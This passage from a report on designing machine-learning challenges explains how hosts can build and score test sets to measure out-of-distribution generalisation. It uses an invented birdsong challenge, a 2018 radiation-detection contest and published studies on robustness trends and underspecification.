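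### Ways to decide what counts as dissimilar

Holding out whole domains is the simplest method, since it requires only a record of where each example came from. Any shortcut tied to one station, hospital or film stops working on the held-out data. However, Li and colleagues found that two domains can have different names but nearly the same contents, which weakens the method.

A host can instead require every test example to lie some distance from every training example. Sculley and colleagues picture a ring around each training example that no test example may cross. In symbols, a test input *x* is acceptable if

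$$\min_i\, d(x, x_i) > r$$

where *x*ᵢ are the training inputs, *d* measures how different two inputs are, and *r* is the radius of the ring. They leave open how to measure difference and how large *r* should be, and the result depends on both. Two clips from the same station may have very different sound waves because one has rain and the other has birdsong. They would pass a test based on the waves alone, yet the hum that gives away the station could be present in both.

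Collecting test data later protects against a different problem, that the answers may already be available somewhere. Sculley and colleagues describe how the host of the Konwinski Prize, a challenge in fixing software, froze the entries for three months and then tested them on problems that users had reported in the meantime. CAFA 5, a challenge in predicting what proteins do, used proteins whose functions no laboratory had yet established. Neither arrangement guarantees new conditions, because next month's clips from the same 20 stations would still be similar to the earlier ones.

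When a task has no natural domains, a host may have to rely on expert judgement. For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an international team of mathematicians wrote new problems so that no entry could have been trained on them. Experts know what belongs to the task, but they may misjudge what is unfamiliar to a model, as the crystal symmetries show. Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*, a comparison of research on generalisation in brains and machines, add that in psychology and neuroscience, whether a test item counts as dissimilar can depend on the experiment's details and aims.

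These methods work better together than alone. In the birdsong challenge, the host could hold out a whole region, use a density map to check that the region's clips differ from the released ones, and ask an ornithologist whether the bird is still identifiable in them.

### Harder data and different labels

Dissimilar data can also lower scores simply because it is harder. Suppose an entry is right on 98% of loud calls and 80% of faint ones, wherever they come from. Faint calls make up 10% of the similar clips and 60% of the dissimilar ones. The entry scores 96.2% on the similar clips and 87.2% on the dissimilar ones, a gap of nine points, even though it doesn't rely on any shortcut. If the host reweighted the similar clips so that faint calls counted for 60% of the score, the gap would disappear.

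*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) presents a method for separating such causes. It divides the change in a model's average penalty into three parts:

- a larger share of examples that are hard but common in the training data
- a changed relation between inputs and answers
- poor performance on examples that are rare in the training data or absent from it

Only the last part directly concerns unfamiliar inputs, so a raw gap can mislead a host who ignores the other two.

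Data from a new hospital may differ in how images are labelled as well as in the images themselves. Radiologists at one hospital may report a faint shadow on an X-ray as pneumonia, while those at another leave it out. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020) finds evidence that such differences matter more than differences between the images. More than half of the prediction tasks in that study transferred well between collections of chest X-rays, while results on the others varied widely, which would be unexpected if only the images had changed. The study attributes the problem to different schools of thought, disagreement between radiologists and varying views about what deserves a mention. It recommends treating each label as defined by its source, such as "NIH Pneumonia" for labels from the US National Institutes of Health.

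A host can separate the two effects by having the first hospital's radiologists relabel a sample of the second hospital's scans. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) writes the change in average penalty as

$$E_1[\ell] - E_0[\ell] = \big(E_1[Z_0] - E_0[Z_0]\big) + E_1[Z_1 - Z_0]$$

Here *E*₀ and *E*₁ are averages over the first and second hospital's scans, and *Z*₀ and *Z*₁ are the expected penalties for a given scan under each hospital's labelling. Suppose an entry is wrong on 10% of scans at the first hospital and 22% at the second. If the first hospital's radiologists label the second hospital's scans, the entry is wrong on only 13% of them. Three of the 12 percentage points then come from the change in scans and nine from the change in labels. An entry that learned the first hospital's labelling convention perfectly would still be penalised where the second hospital's labels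 differ, so a fair challenge would apply one convention to both halves of the test set.

### Models that may have seen the dissimilar data

So far, dissimilar has meant unlike the data that the host released. But many entrants start from a model pretrained on a large and varied collection, often from the web. That collection may include many examples of data that the host's training set lacks.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters for CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. Researchers had long used drawings and sketches as dissimilar test data for models trained on photographs, and CLIP did unusually well on them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues built a classifier to tell photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions, and used it to extract 57 million photographs from a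 web collection of about 200 million images. They then trained CLIP from scratch on these photographs alone and on other sets of the same size:

| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

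Without renditions in training, the model lost more than half of its accuracy on them and almost none on photographs. On most rendition test sets, the loss was similar whether the training set had 4 million images or 57 million. The model trained on photographs still recognised some drawings, so it generalised, but far less than CLIP's usual scores suggest.

Removing copies of the test images from the training data is not enough to make the test data dissimilar. Researchers deleted the images most similar to several test sets from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later showed that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, such as drawings. The ring around each training example has the same weakness, since every test drawing could lie outside the rings even if the model had seen millions of other drawings.

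Often nobody outside the company that made a model can check what data it was trained on. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call training data fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if outsiders have only summary statistics or an unrepresentative part, and unobservable if there is no sample. Pretraining data often fall into the last two categories. Models also go through several stages of training, so an input can resemble the data from one stage but not another. For example, a coding request in an odd format may resemble the pretraining data but not the later examples that taught the model to follow instructions. If the model fails on such a request, it may have the relevant knowledge but misinterpret what the user wants.

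Organisers can partly check whether test data overlaps with a model's training data. *OODBench* (2026), a set of unusual images for testing models that handle pictures and text, compares its images with the training data of open models. It estimates with 95% confidence that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of such models. Rauch and colleagues left BirdNET, a widely used bird-recognition model, out of their comparison because its training data might have included their test recordings. *CausalArena* (2026), a benchmark for programs that infer causes from data, chooses a separate set of unfamiliar categories for each pretrained method, based on what its makers say they trained it on. Few categories are unfamiliar to all the methods, and new models would leave even fewer. In a challenge with one prize, though, separate test sets would make the scores hard to compare.

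How much prior exposure matters depends on what the host wants to conclude. If the conservation group needs software for the second forest region, an entry that works there because its pretrained model was trained on recordings of that region's birds is still useful. If the group wants to know whether the software will work in a third region that no one has recorded, the same score could be misleading. New recordings would rule out copies of the test clips in the pretraining data, but the model might still have learned from thousands of older recordings made in the second region.

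## How to build a test set with both kinds of data

After deciding which conditions belong to the task, a host must divide the examples among the training set, the public test set and the private test set. Anderson-Cook and colleagues choose the conditions for each set deliberately, with methods statisticians use to plan experiments. A random division would instead give all three sets the same conditions.

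### Nested sets with holes

Their procedure works as follows:

1. Collect a superset, a pool of labelled examples much larger than the challenge needs.
2. With experts in the subject, list the factors that vary between examples, and decide what range of each factor a good entry should handle.
3. Run the best existing method on the whole superset to find out which conditions are easy and which are hard.
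4. Draw the private test set from the entire range. Draw the public test set from a smaller region that contains few or none of the hardest conditions, and the training set from a region that is smaller still.
5. Leave holes inside the two smaller regions, so that some conditions in the middle of the range are missing as well.

In a companion article, *Improved Learning from Data Competitions through Strategic Design*, Anderson-Cook, Lu and colleagues (2019) place a precise definition of the problem before all these steps.

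Suppose that the conservation group in the invented birdsong challenge knows how far away the bird was in each clip. It could divide the clips by distance like this:

| Distance of the bird | Training set | Public test set | Private test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | yes | yes | yes |
| 20–30 m | no | yes | yes |
| 30–50 m | yes | yes | yes |
| 50–60 m | no | no | yes |
| 60–80 m | yes | yes | yes |
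| 80–100 m | no | yes | yes |
| 100–120 m | no | no | yes |

Teams have no labelled clips from 20–30 metres or 80–100 metres, but their public scores give them some feedback on those distances. They get no feedback on 50–60 metres, where an entry must interpolate, or on 100–120 metres, where it must extrapolate. An entry that does well at 45 and 65 metres but badly at 55 has probably fitted the training distances too closely.

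The private set in this design contains both kinds of test data. Clips from distances that the training set covers are similar, at least in that respect, and the others are dissimilar. The host only has to record each clip's distance band and score the bands separately.

The holes are more useful than the outer edge for judging generalisation. A call from 110 metres is both unfamiliar and faint, and either could explain a low score. Scores in a hole are easier to interpret, because the scores on either side indicate how hard the clips inside should be. A host who mainly wants to detect shortcuts should therefore put more effort into the holes. Holding back parts of several ranges at once shrinks the training set quickly, which is one reason to start with a large superset.

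### How hard the examples should be

A clip that every entry gets right, or every entry gets wrong, doesn't help the host rank them because it adds the same amount to every score. In the paired comparison of two entries, its difference *d*ᵢ is zero. If two entries each have a probability *p* of getting a clip right, and their errors are independent, they disagree on it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50% when *p* is 0.5, but only about 2% when *p* is 0.99, so a thousand clips of the easier kind would produce about 20 disagreements.

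This suggests using only examples with a success probability of 0.5. But a host may also want to know how quickly an entry gets worse as conditions get harder, and examples of a single difficulty contain no information about that. Anderson-Cook and colleagues cite a standard result for a case with one factor *x*, such as distance, and a logistic model of success:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = a + bx$$

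The host wants to estimate *a* and *b*, which fix the position and steepness of the curve. The D-optimal design is the one that makes the joint uncertainty about the two numbers as small as possible. For this model it puts half of the examples at *z* = *c* and half at *z* = −*c*. Each example carries information in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest in the middle of the curve, while a wider spacing pins down the steepness better. The best compromise maximises the product

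$$c\,p(1-p), \quad\text{which requires}\quad c\,(2p-1) = 1$$

The solution is *c* ≈ 1.543. The success probabilities at the two points are then 0.824 and 0.176.

A real challenge has many factors and many entries, and nobody knows the curves beforehand. Anderson-Cook and colleagues therefore use the two numbers as rough limits and apply them to two curves, one for the best method available before the challenge and one for the best performance that experts can imagine by the end of it. Suppose that existing software detects 82% of calls at 40 metres, and ornithologists think that an outstanding program would still detect 18% at 150 metres. The most informative clips lie between those distances, because the old software rarely fails on closer calls and even the outstanding program would rarely detect more distant ones.

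The existing software is an imperfect guide, since a new kind of entry may do badly on clips that the software handles well. In their own challenge, Anderson-Cook and colleagues kept the entire range of every factor and gave more weight to the promising parts. Such weighting also changes what a score means, so 75% accuracy on deliberately difficult clips does not predict accuracy in the forest, where most calls may be easy. A host that needs a forecast can reweight the results afterwards if it knows how often each condition occurs in practice.

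### A challenge on finding radioactive material

Anderson-Cook and colleagues used the procedure for their challenge on detecting radioactive material from a moving vehicle. The challenge ran from February to May 2018 and was open to people at or affiliated with US government laboratories. Each example, or run, was a simulated recording from one drive down a city street. Entrants had to say whether the street contained a radioactive source and, if so, identify and locate it. There were six kinds of source, including weapons-grade plutonium, medical iodine, and a mixture of enriched uranium and medical technetium. The task was difficult because ordinary buildings and pavements are also slightly radioactive, and granite gives a different reading from brick.

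Oak Ridge National Laboratory generated the runs, each from more than 100 settings. The hosts limited the training and test data together to 10 gigabytes to keep the download manageable. They selected the runs from a superset ten times the size of the final data, so they could be strict about which runs went where. They ran the best available algorithm on the whole superset, then fitted a logistic model for each kind of source and another for runs without a source. The models estimated the algorithm's chance of success from the vehicle's speed, the background radiation and, where there was a source, its strength and shielding.

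They then divided the conditions among the three sets:

| Factor | Training set | Public test set | Private test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street layouts | half | three quarters | all |
| Positions of the source | half | three quarters | all |
| Speed, shielding and background | part of the range | a different part-range | full range |

The hosts used speed, shielding and background to test extrapolation. A fast vehicle spends less time near the source, and shielding blocks some of the radiation, so the hosts held back harder conditions of these kinds. They used layouts and positions to test interpolation. They considered the layouts about equally difficult, so the layouts are the better test of whether an entry had merely learned the streets in the training set.

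Even a good simulator offers limited variety. *Data for training and testing radiation detection algorithms in an urban environment* (Ghawaly, Nicholson and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 public challenge on the same problem. The developers built streets from seven interchangeable blocks, which they arranged in eight ways with 15 possible source positions. They also varied the natural radioactivity of the materials, the lane and the start and end points, to make it harder for a program to memorise the streets. But even thousands of files built this way would cover only eight street layouts.

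The hosts of the 2018 challenge treated the entrants as adversaries who would use any information in the files, intended or not. If each kind of source had appeared equally often, a team could have adjusted its answers until every kind had the same total. The hosts therefore used slightly different numbers of runs for each source, and different proportions in the public and private sets. They also mixed the public and private files and put the runs with and without a source in random order, so that a run's position in the list would reveal nothing.

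Omitting this last precaution caused trouble in a 2025 challenge on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The challenge attracted 1,183 teams and individual participants. According to the NeurIPS EEG competition's *Leaderboard* (2025), the organisers failed to randomise the order of the samples in one of the two tasks. Neighbouring samples probably came from the same person, and some teams exploited this. Entrants who asked whether this was allowed received contradictory answers. The organisers ended up awarding prizes for the two tasks separately and added $2,500 to the prize pool.

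### Results by condition

Sixteen teams entered the 2018 radiation challenge and made nearly 1,000 submissions. A team of mainly radiation experts from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory came first, and five statisticians from Los Alamos National Laboratory came second with a close overall score. The winning entry detected about 75% of the sources and correctly reported no source in about 93% of the runs without one.

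The hosts knew the conditions of every run, so they could look for differences that the overall scores did not show. In the 1,847 runs with plutonium, the top two teams got different results on 219, or 12%. Both identified the plutonium in 930 runs. Berkeley alone identified it in another 138, and Los Alamos alone in another 37. Anderson-Cook and colleagues see such differences as an opportunity to combine entries into a better one. For plutonium the gain would have been small, because a combination that was correct whenever either team was correct would have identified 59.8% of the sources, compared with Berkeley's 57.8%.

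Counts like these show that two entries differ but leave open where. The hosts therefore fitted a logistic model to each top team's results for each kind of source:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{signal} + \beta_2\,\text{shielding} + \beta_3\,\text{speed} + \beta_4\,\text{layout} + \beta_5\,\text{lane})}}$$

Here *signal* is the strength of the source relative to the background. Each coefficient β gives the effect of one factor with the others held fixed. A table of raw percentages cannot separate these effects if, for example, the shielded sources were also the weak ones. The hosts added curved terms and interactions between factors where the data supported them.

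Both top teams nearly always identified shielded plutonium when the signal was strong and the vehicle slow. Neither had more than a 20% chance of identifying it when the signal was weak and the vehicle fast. Berkeley, the winner, had its main advantage with weak signals at low speeds. Los Alamos, which came second, appeared slightly better with stronger signals at high speeds, but that difference was not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. On runs with no source, Los Alamos was right more often than Berkeley at most speeds, so a city that cared most about avoiding false alarms might prefer the Los Alamos entry.

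The street layout rarely had a significant effect on success. Since the training set contained only half of the layouts, this is mild evidence that the best entries did not depend on having trained on a layout. A host could get stronger evidence by directly comparing layouts inside and outside the training set, using a term in the statistical model for whether the training set included the layout. This would not work for speed if the training set excluded every run above a certain speed, because the model could not separate the effect of an unfamiliar speed from the effect of a high one.

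### Choosing a scoring rule

The host may learn a lot from a breakdown by condition, but it also needs a rule for choosing the winner, which it must set before seeing any entries. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers for five invented entries in the birdsong challenge, which has 1,000 test clips from 20 familiar stations and 1,000 from 10 new ones.

| Entry | Similar clips | Dissimilar clips | All clips pooled | Equal weight per station | Worst station |
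|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 66 | 81.0 | 86.0 | 52 |
| B | 88 | 76 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 60 |
| C | 82 | 79 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 64 |
| D | 70 | 82 | 76.0 | 74.0 | 62 |
| E | 81 | 77 | 79.0 | 79.7 | 74 |

B wins if the host pools all the clips, A wins if every station has equal weight, and E wins if only the worst station counts. D wins if only the dissimilar clips count. If the host requires at least 80% on the similar clips and then ranks by the dissimilar ones, D is eliminated and C wins.

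Pooling is the simplest rule, but it makes the outcome depend on how many clips of each kind the host happened to have. It also distorts metrics that rank all the examples together, such as the AUC. Suppose the bird calls in half of the similar clips and 5% of the dissimilar ones. An entry that gives every similar clip a 1 and every dissimilar clip a 0 is useless within either region, where its AUC is 50%. Yet its AUC on the pooled clips is 78%, because most clips with the bird are similar and most clips without it are dissimilar.

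The hosts of BELKA, a challenge on predicting which molecules bind to which proteins, made a mistake of this kind. According to their slides, NeurIPS's *BELKA* (2024), they first calculated average precision, another ranking metric, over all groups of test data together. During the challenge they switched to averaging separate scores, one for each combination of a protein and a type of test molecule.

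Giving each domain equal weight avoids that problem, but the result then depends on how the host divides the data into domains. In the table, A wins under this rule despite having the lowest score in the new region, because two thirds of the stations are familiar. If the host wants the two regions to count equally, it should average the stations within each region before averaging the regions.

Some hosts use a harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lowest score than an ordinary average does. An entry with 90% on similar data and 50% on dissimilar data has an ordinary average of 70% and a harmonic mean of about 64%, while an entry with 70% on both gets 70% either way. Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2025), in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2*, use a harmonic mean to score a challenge on detecting faulty machines by their sound. For each type of machine, teams had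 990 training clips from the original operating conditions and only ten from changed conditions. The official score is a harmonic mean over all machine types and includes a separate AUC for each set of conditions. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) notes that entrants lose a great deal if they improve their results under one set of conditions at the other's expense.

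Ranking entries by their worst domain suits a host who cannot accept failure anywhere, but the result is very sensitive to chance. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) reports this problem with the camera-trap photographs in WILDS, where a few locations have so few examples that one error can dominate the worst-location score. Its remedy is to leave out locations with fewer than 50 examples and average the others. Larger domains reduce the problem but don't remove it. If an entry's true accuracy is 80% at each of the ten new stations, and the host has 100 independent clips from each, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 74% on average, because the host is picking the unluckiest score.

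Ranking by dissimilar data alone matches the aim of a host who wants software for new places. In the table, however, the winner would be D, which scores only 70% on the familiar stations, and that would be odd for an entry that had learned to recognise the bird. A minimum score on similar data excludes such entries, but a host should set it low. Entries with the best scores on similar data sometimes do poorly on dissimilar data, and *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) criticises earlier comparisons for discarding every model that fell short of the best similar-data score. Such a filter can remove the models that generalise best. Raising the minimum from 80% to 85% would move the birdsong prize from C to B.

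OOD-CV (2022), a challenge in recognising everyday objects in unusual poses, weather and surroundings, required image classification entries to score below 91.1% on similar data to be valid. The hosts ranked the valid entries by their scores on dissimilar data. They set the limit by training baseline models five times and adding three standard deviations to the mean score. A limit like this stops a team from winning with a model that is better at everything, which makes sense if the host wants to study robustness for its own sake. It would be a bad rule for the conservation group, because it would disqualify an entry that scored 95% in the old region and 92% in the new one.

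Escalante and colleagues advise hosts to pursue one main question with one metric, because combining several aims may reward progress on the wrong one. If a host has two questions, they suggest separate tracks, perhaps with a larger prize for a team that wins both. A conservation group that needs software for both regions could set up a track for each.

The host can try any scoring rule on made-up entries before the challenge opens. Anderson-Cook and colleagues, who had to combine scores for detecting, identifying and locating a source, made mock entries with known faults, such as one that was right about everything except enriched uranium. They then adjusted the weights until the ranking agreed with their experts' priorities. The conservation group could do the same with a station recogniser that scores 95% on similar clips and 50% on dissimilar ones. With equal weight per station, it would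 tie with an entry that was right 80% of the time in both regions, and the group would know it needed another rule. For a host concerned mainly with new places, the best rule is probably to require a modest minimum score on similar data and then rank entries by their scores on dissimilar data.

### Reasons to keep the similar data

Even if the dissimilar data decide the winner, the similar data help to explain a low score, which is a reason to keep them rather than spend all the effort on recordings from new places. Suppose two entries both score 55% in the new region, but on familiar stations one scores 57% and the other 94%. The first has hardly learned anything, while the second has learned something that fails to transfer, and its makers might fix it with more varied training data.

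Similar data also help when every entry does badly on the dissimilar data. If the same entries do well on familiar stations, the labels for those stations and the scoring program are probably sound, and the host can focus on whether the new clips were too hard or mislabelled.

Similar data can also expose entries that specialise in the new conditions. A team may discover from public scores that a pattern is reversed in the dissimilar data, and build an entry to exploit this. Researchers did something like this with VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images in which the usual answers differ between the training and test data. Such an entry does well on the dissimilar data without having learned the task, but its score on similar data falls.

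This check fails if the entry can tell which kind of clip it has received and switch between two strategies. Nishida and colleagues made switching harder by withholding the operating conditions of the test clips and requiring a single threshold for all of them. Hiding the labels is a sensible minimum, but if the two regions sound different, an entry may still be able to tell them apart.

### What to tell the entrants

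Anderson-Cook and colleagues recommend telling entrants plainly that the training, public and private data differ. They consider this a matter of fairness, and they expect it to steer teams towards the general problem. A team that expects the private data to resemble the public data will reasonably submit its model with the best public score, which may be a poor choice if the host has changed the conditions.

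The full title of the 2022 PRINCE challenge stated its purpose with the words "Out-of-distribution Generalization", but some entrants still felt misled. According to ECML PKDD's *Discovery Challenges*, teams used data from Criteo, an advertising company, to predict how shoppers would behave. Each domain was a type of business, such as travel, insurance or retail, and teams had labelled data from three domains. During a development phase of about two months, they got scores on a domain missing from the training data. The final phase used another unseen domain.

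An organiser, replying to a question by SirPopiel (2022) in *Clarification on the evaluation metric and on hashing*, explained that the test set mixed several domains and also included examples from the same distribution as the training data. The organiser added that the leaderboard showed a separate score for these examples.

When the final results came out, ColdWheels (2022) complained in *Clarification on final evaluation* that the ranking had completely changed, and asked what the development leaderboard had been for. The next day ColdWheels wrote that teams had "squandered our time in dev phase". The organiser replied that the change of domain was deliberate, because teams could otherwise have tuned their models to the domain they were being scored on. The organiser added that chasing first place on the development leaderboard had not necessarily been a good idea, and that the documentation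 had warned that choosing a model would be a large part of the challenge. The winning entry had come first on the development domain, the final domain and a third that the organisers used to test robustness.

That last fact is good evidence for the winner. If 20 equally good entries had competed and their luck on each domain were independent, an entry that led on one domain by chance would have had a 1 in 400 chance of leading on the other two as well. But the entrants had a fair complaint about the rules. The organiser told mariofilho (2022), in *how to select additional final subs?*, that the platform automatically entered each team's development submission with the best score on the unseen development domain. Teams could add only two others. The organiser later said that the automatically entered submission might not be the best one to choose. Teams could also make up to 30 submissions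 a day, which made it easy to tune entries to the development leaderboard.

A host can reduce this kind of frustration by giving teams a better way to choose their final entries. If the released data cover several labelled domains, a team can train on all but one, test on the remaining one, and repeat this for each domain. The PRINCE organisers had this in mind when they added a domain to the public data shortly before the start, as eustache (2022) announced in *updated public data and starting kit*. With so few domains the results are rough, but they cover several changes of conditions, while the development score covered only one. The host should also state that the public and private dissimilar data come from different domains, and let teams pick all their final entries themselves.

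The host can do all of this without revealing the private conditions. If the conservation group named the second forest region, teams could collect recordings there and train on them, and the region would no longer be unfamiliar to their entries.

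## What the two scores show about an entry

When the challenge closes, the host has two scores for each entry, one on similar clips and one on dissimilar clips. If both are high, the host would like to conclude that the entry learned something that holds under new conditions. The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

1. The entry scored well on both kinds of test data.
2. An entry that did well on the similar data by chance would rarely do well on the dissimilar data too.
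3. An entry that did well on the similar data through a shortcut would rarely do well on the dissimilar data too.

The conclusion is only probable, and how probable depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose that, among the entries with at least 80% on the similar clips, half have learned the call and half rely on a shortcut. In the new region, 60% of the entries that learned the call reach 75%, but only 5% of the shortcut entries do. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an entry with two high scores has learned the call is

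$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.60}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.92$$

If the new region is less different than the host thought and 40% of the shortcut entries reach 75% there, the chance that an entry reaching 75% has learned the call drops to 60%. With the original figures, failure is weaker evidence than success. An entry that falls short in the new region has only a 70% chance of relying on a shortcut, because many entries that learned the call also fall short.

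### What counts as a good score

The first premise requires a standard for what counts as a good score. An accuracy of 77% in the new region is excellent if the bird is hard to hear there, but poor if the recordings are clear. A host can get this standard from the other entries, because entries that score higher on the similar data usually score higher on the dissimilar data too.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's score on dissimilar data against its score on similar data. The models ranged from nearest neighbours, a classical method that looks up the most similar training examples, to large neural networks. On most pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. The line is straight only on the probit scale, Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84%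 becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. In the table, *R*² is the share of the variation in dissimilar scores that the line accounts for.

| Similar data | Dissimilar data | Models | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet photographs | A rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
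| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues also varied the models' settings, stopped training early, and trained on between 1% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set. These changes moved a model along the line but not off it. They also describe an earlier experiment that showed the same pattern in language. When models for the SQuAD question-answering benchmark were tested on questions about passages from three sources other than Wikipedia, they all lost accuracy, but their ranking often stayed the same.

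A simple mathematical model explains how such a line can arise. Each example is a long list of numbers, its label is 1 or −1, and examples with the same label scatter around a common centre. Under the new conditions, the distance between the two centres shrinks by a factor α, the scatter grows by a factor γ, and the centres also shift in a random direction. Miller and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers, with enough numbers in the list,

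$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{dissimilar}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{similar}})$$

With thousands of dimensions, a random direction almost certainly overlaps little with the features any particular classifier uses. The random shift therefore makes little difference, and the weaker signal and larger scatter affect every classifier by the same rule. The proof assumes the classifiers contain no information about the shift's direction. A model pretrained on relevant data may contain some, and can then lie above the line.

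### Off-trend advantage

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give an example of why a dissimilar score is hard to interpret alone. One model scores 80% on a standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model wins on the shifted data, but it lost 14 points where the first lost five, and it may be ahead only because it is more accurate in general. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with the trend. They call the difference effective robustness, and it is the off-trend advantage in this report's terms:

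$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{dissimilar}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{similar}}(f)\big)$$

The function β gives the score on dissimilar data that the trend predicts from a score on similar data. Taori and colleagues fit β to models that had no special treatment for robustness.

This example uses three new entries in the invented birdsong challenge, separate from the five that illustrated the scoring rules. In it, every other entry scores 12 points lower on the dissimilar test data than on the similar data.

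| Entry | Similar clips | Dissimilar clips | Gap | Trend prediction | Off-trend advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 71% | 13 | 72% | −1 |
| B | 82% | 77% | 5 | 70% | +7 |
| C | 74% | 61% | 13 | 62% | −1 |

If all three entries were exactly on the trend, they would score 72%, 70% and 62% in the new region, the same order as on the similar clips. The host would learn how much accuracy falls there but nothing new about which entry is best. The dissimilar clips change the ranking because B departs from the trend: A leads by two points on familiar stations, but B leads by six in the new region. With 1,000 independent clips of each kind, the standard error of an off-trend advantage is about 1.8 points, so the luckiest of 100 on-trend entries would appear to have an advantage of about 4.5 points. B's advantage of seven points is larger, although correlated clips would make its lead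 less certain.

The raw gap between the two scores would be a poor substitute. A and C have the same gap, yet A is ten points better in both regions. An entry that scores 55% on the similar clips and 50% on the dissimilar ones has the same five-point gap as B, though it does no better than chance on the dissimilar clips, and an entry that guesses on every clip has no gap.

Off-trend advantage can go wrong in a similar way if the trend is too crude. For the useless entry with scores of 55% and 50%, subtracting 12 points from the first score gives a prediction of 43%, and so the same seven-point advantage as B. A trend on the probit scale avoids this because it can pass through 50% on both axes. With α/γ = 0.6, it predicts about 72%, 71% and 65% for A, B and C. B is still six points above the trend, but the useless entry is three points below it.

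Even with a good trend, an off-trend advantage is not enough to make an entry useful. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to images had an average advantage of 6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames. But those with a standard design scored an average of 8.5 points lower on it than the same design without that training. They had an advantage only relative to their low standard scores. A host should therefore check the dissimilar score as well as the advantage.

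Large advantages were rare among the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested. On new collections of photographs, the accurate models above the trend had mostly trained on far more data than the others, and the leading ones beat the trend by one to two points. One model trained on 300 million images was slightly below the trend, so quantity alone did not explain the advantage. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that more training data of the same kind raises accuracy without changing effective robustness. If B's team used extra recordings from elsewhere, its advantage may come from those recordings rather than from a better way of learning from the released clips.

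### Models with equal scores and different behaviour

The trend describes large groups of models, but models with almost the same score on similar test data can still behave very differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave an early demonstration in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained the language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained model and used the same training data, differing only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On similar test data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

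For dissimilar data, McCoy and colleagues used sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, which gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows the accuracy of the 100 copies on pairs where this shortcut fails. Guessing would score 50%.

| Type of sentence pair | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
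|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object change places | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The subject has an extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The first sentence is in the passive voice | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A copy with 0% gave the shortcut's answer every time. All the copies failed on passive sentences, so a host could not have fixed the problem by choosing a different one. On the other two types, the outcome depended heavily on which copy the host had. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence that the copies had found two distinct solutions. The relatively successful copies and the failed ones lie in separate basins, which are regions of low error with higher error between them.

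D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same score on similar data. That score can't show which of them will work on other data. They distinguish this from a conflict built into the training data, where the best model for similar data has to use a misleading pattern. Such a conflict should give identically trained models the same faults, while underspecification makes their faults differ.

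D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not clearly predict its score on altered ones, nor did its score on one alteration clearly predict its score on another. Scores varied less on new photographs of objects in unusual settings, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but still more than random errors would explain. Copies of a larger model with far more pretraining data also varied more on altered photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 on those with altered contrast.

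A model for detecting diabetic eye disease showed a similar pattern. The AUC of ten copies of the model varied more on 287 images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on 3,712 standard test images. The smaller number of images did not explain the difference.

### Judging one model or a method

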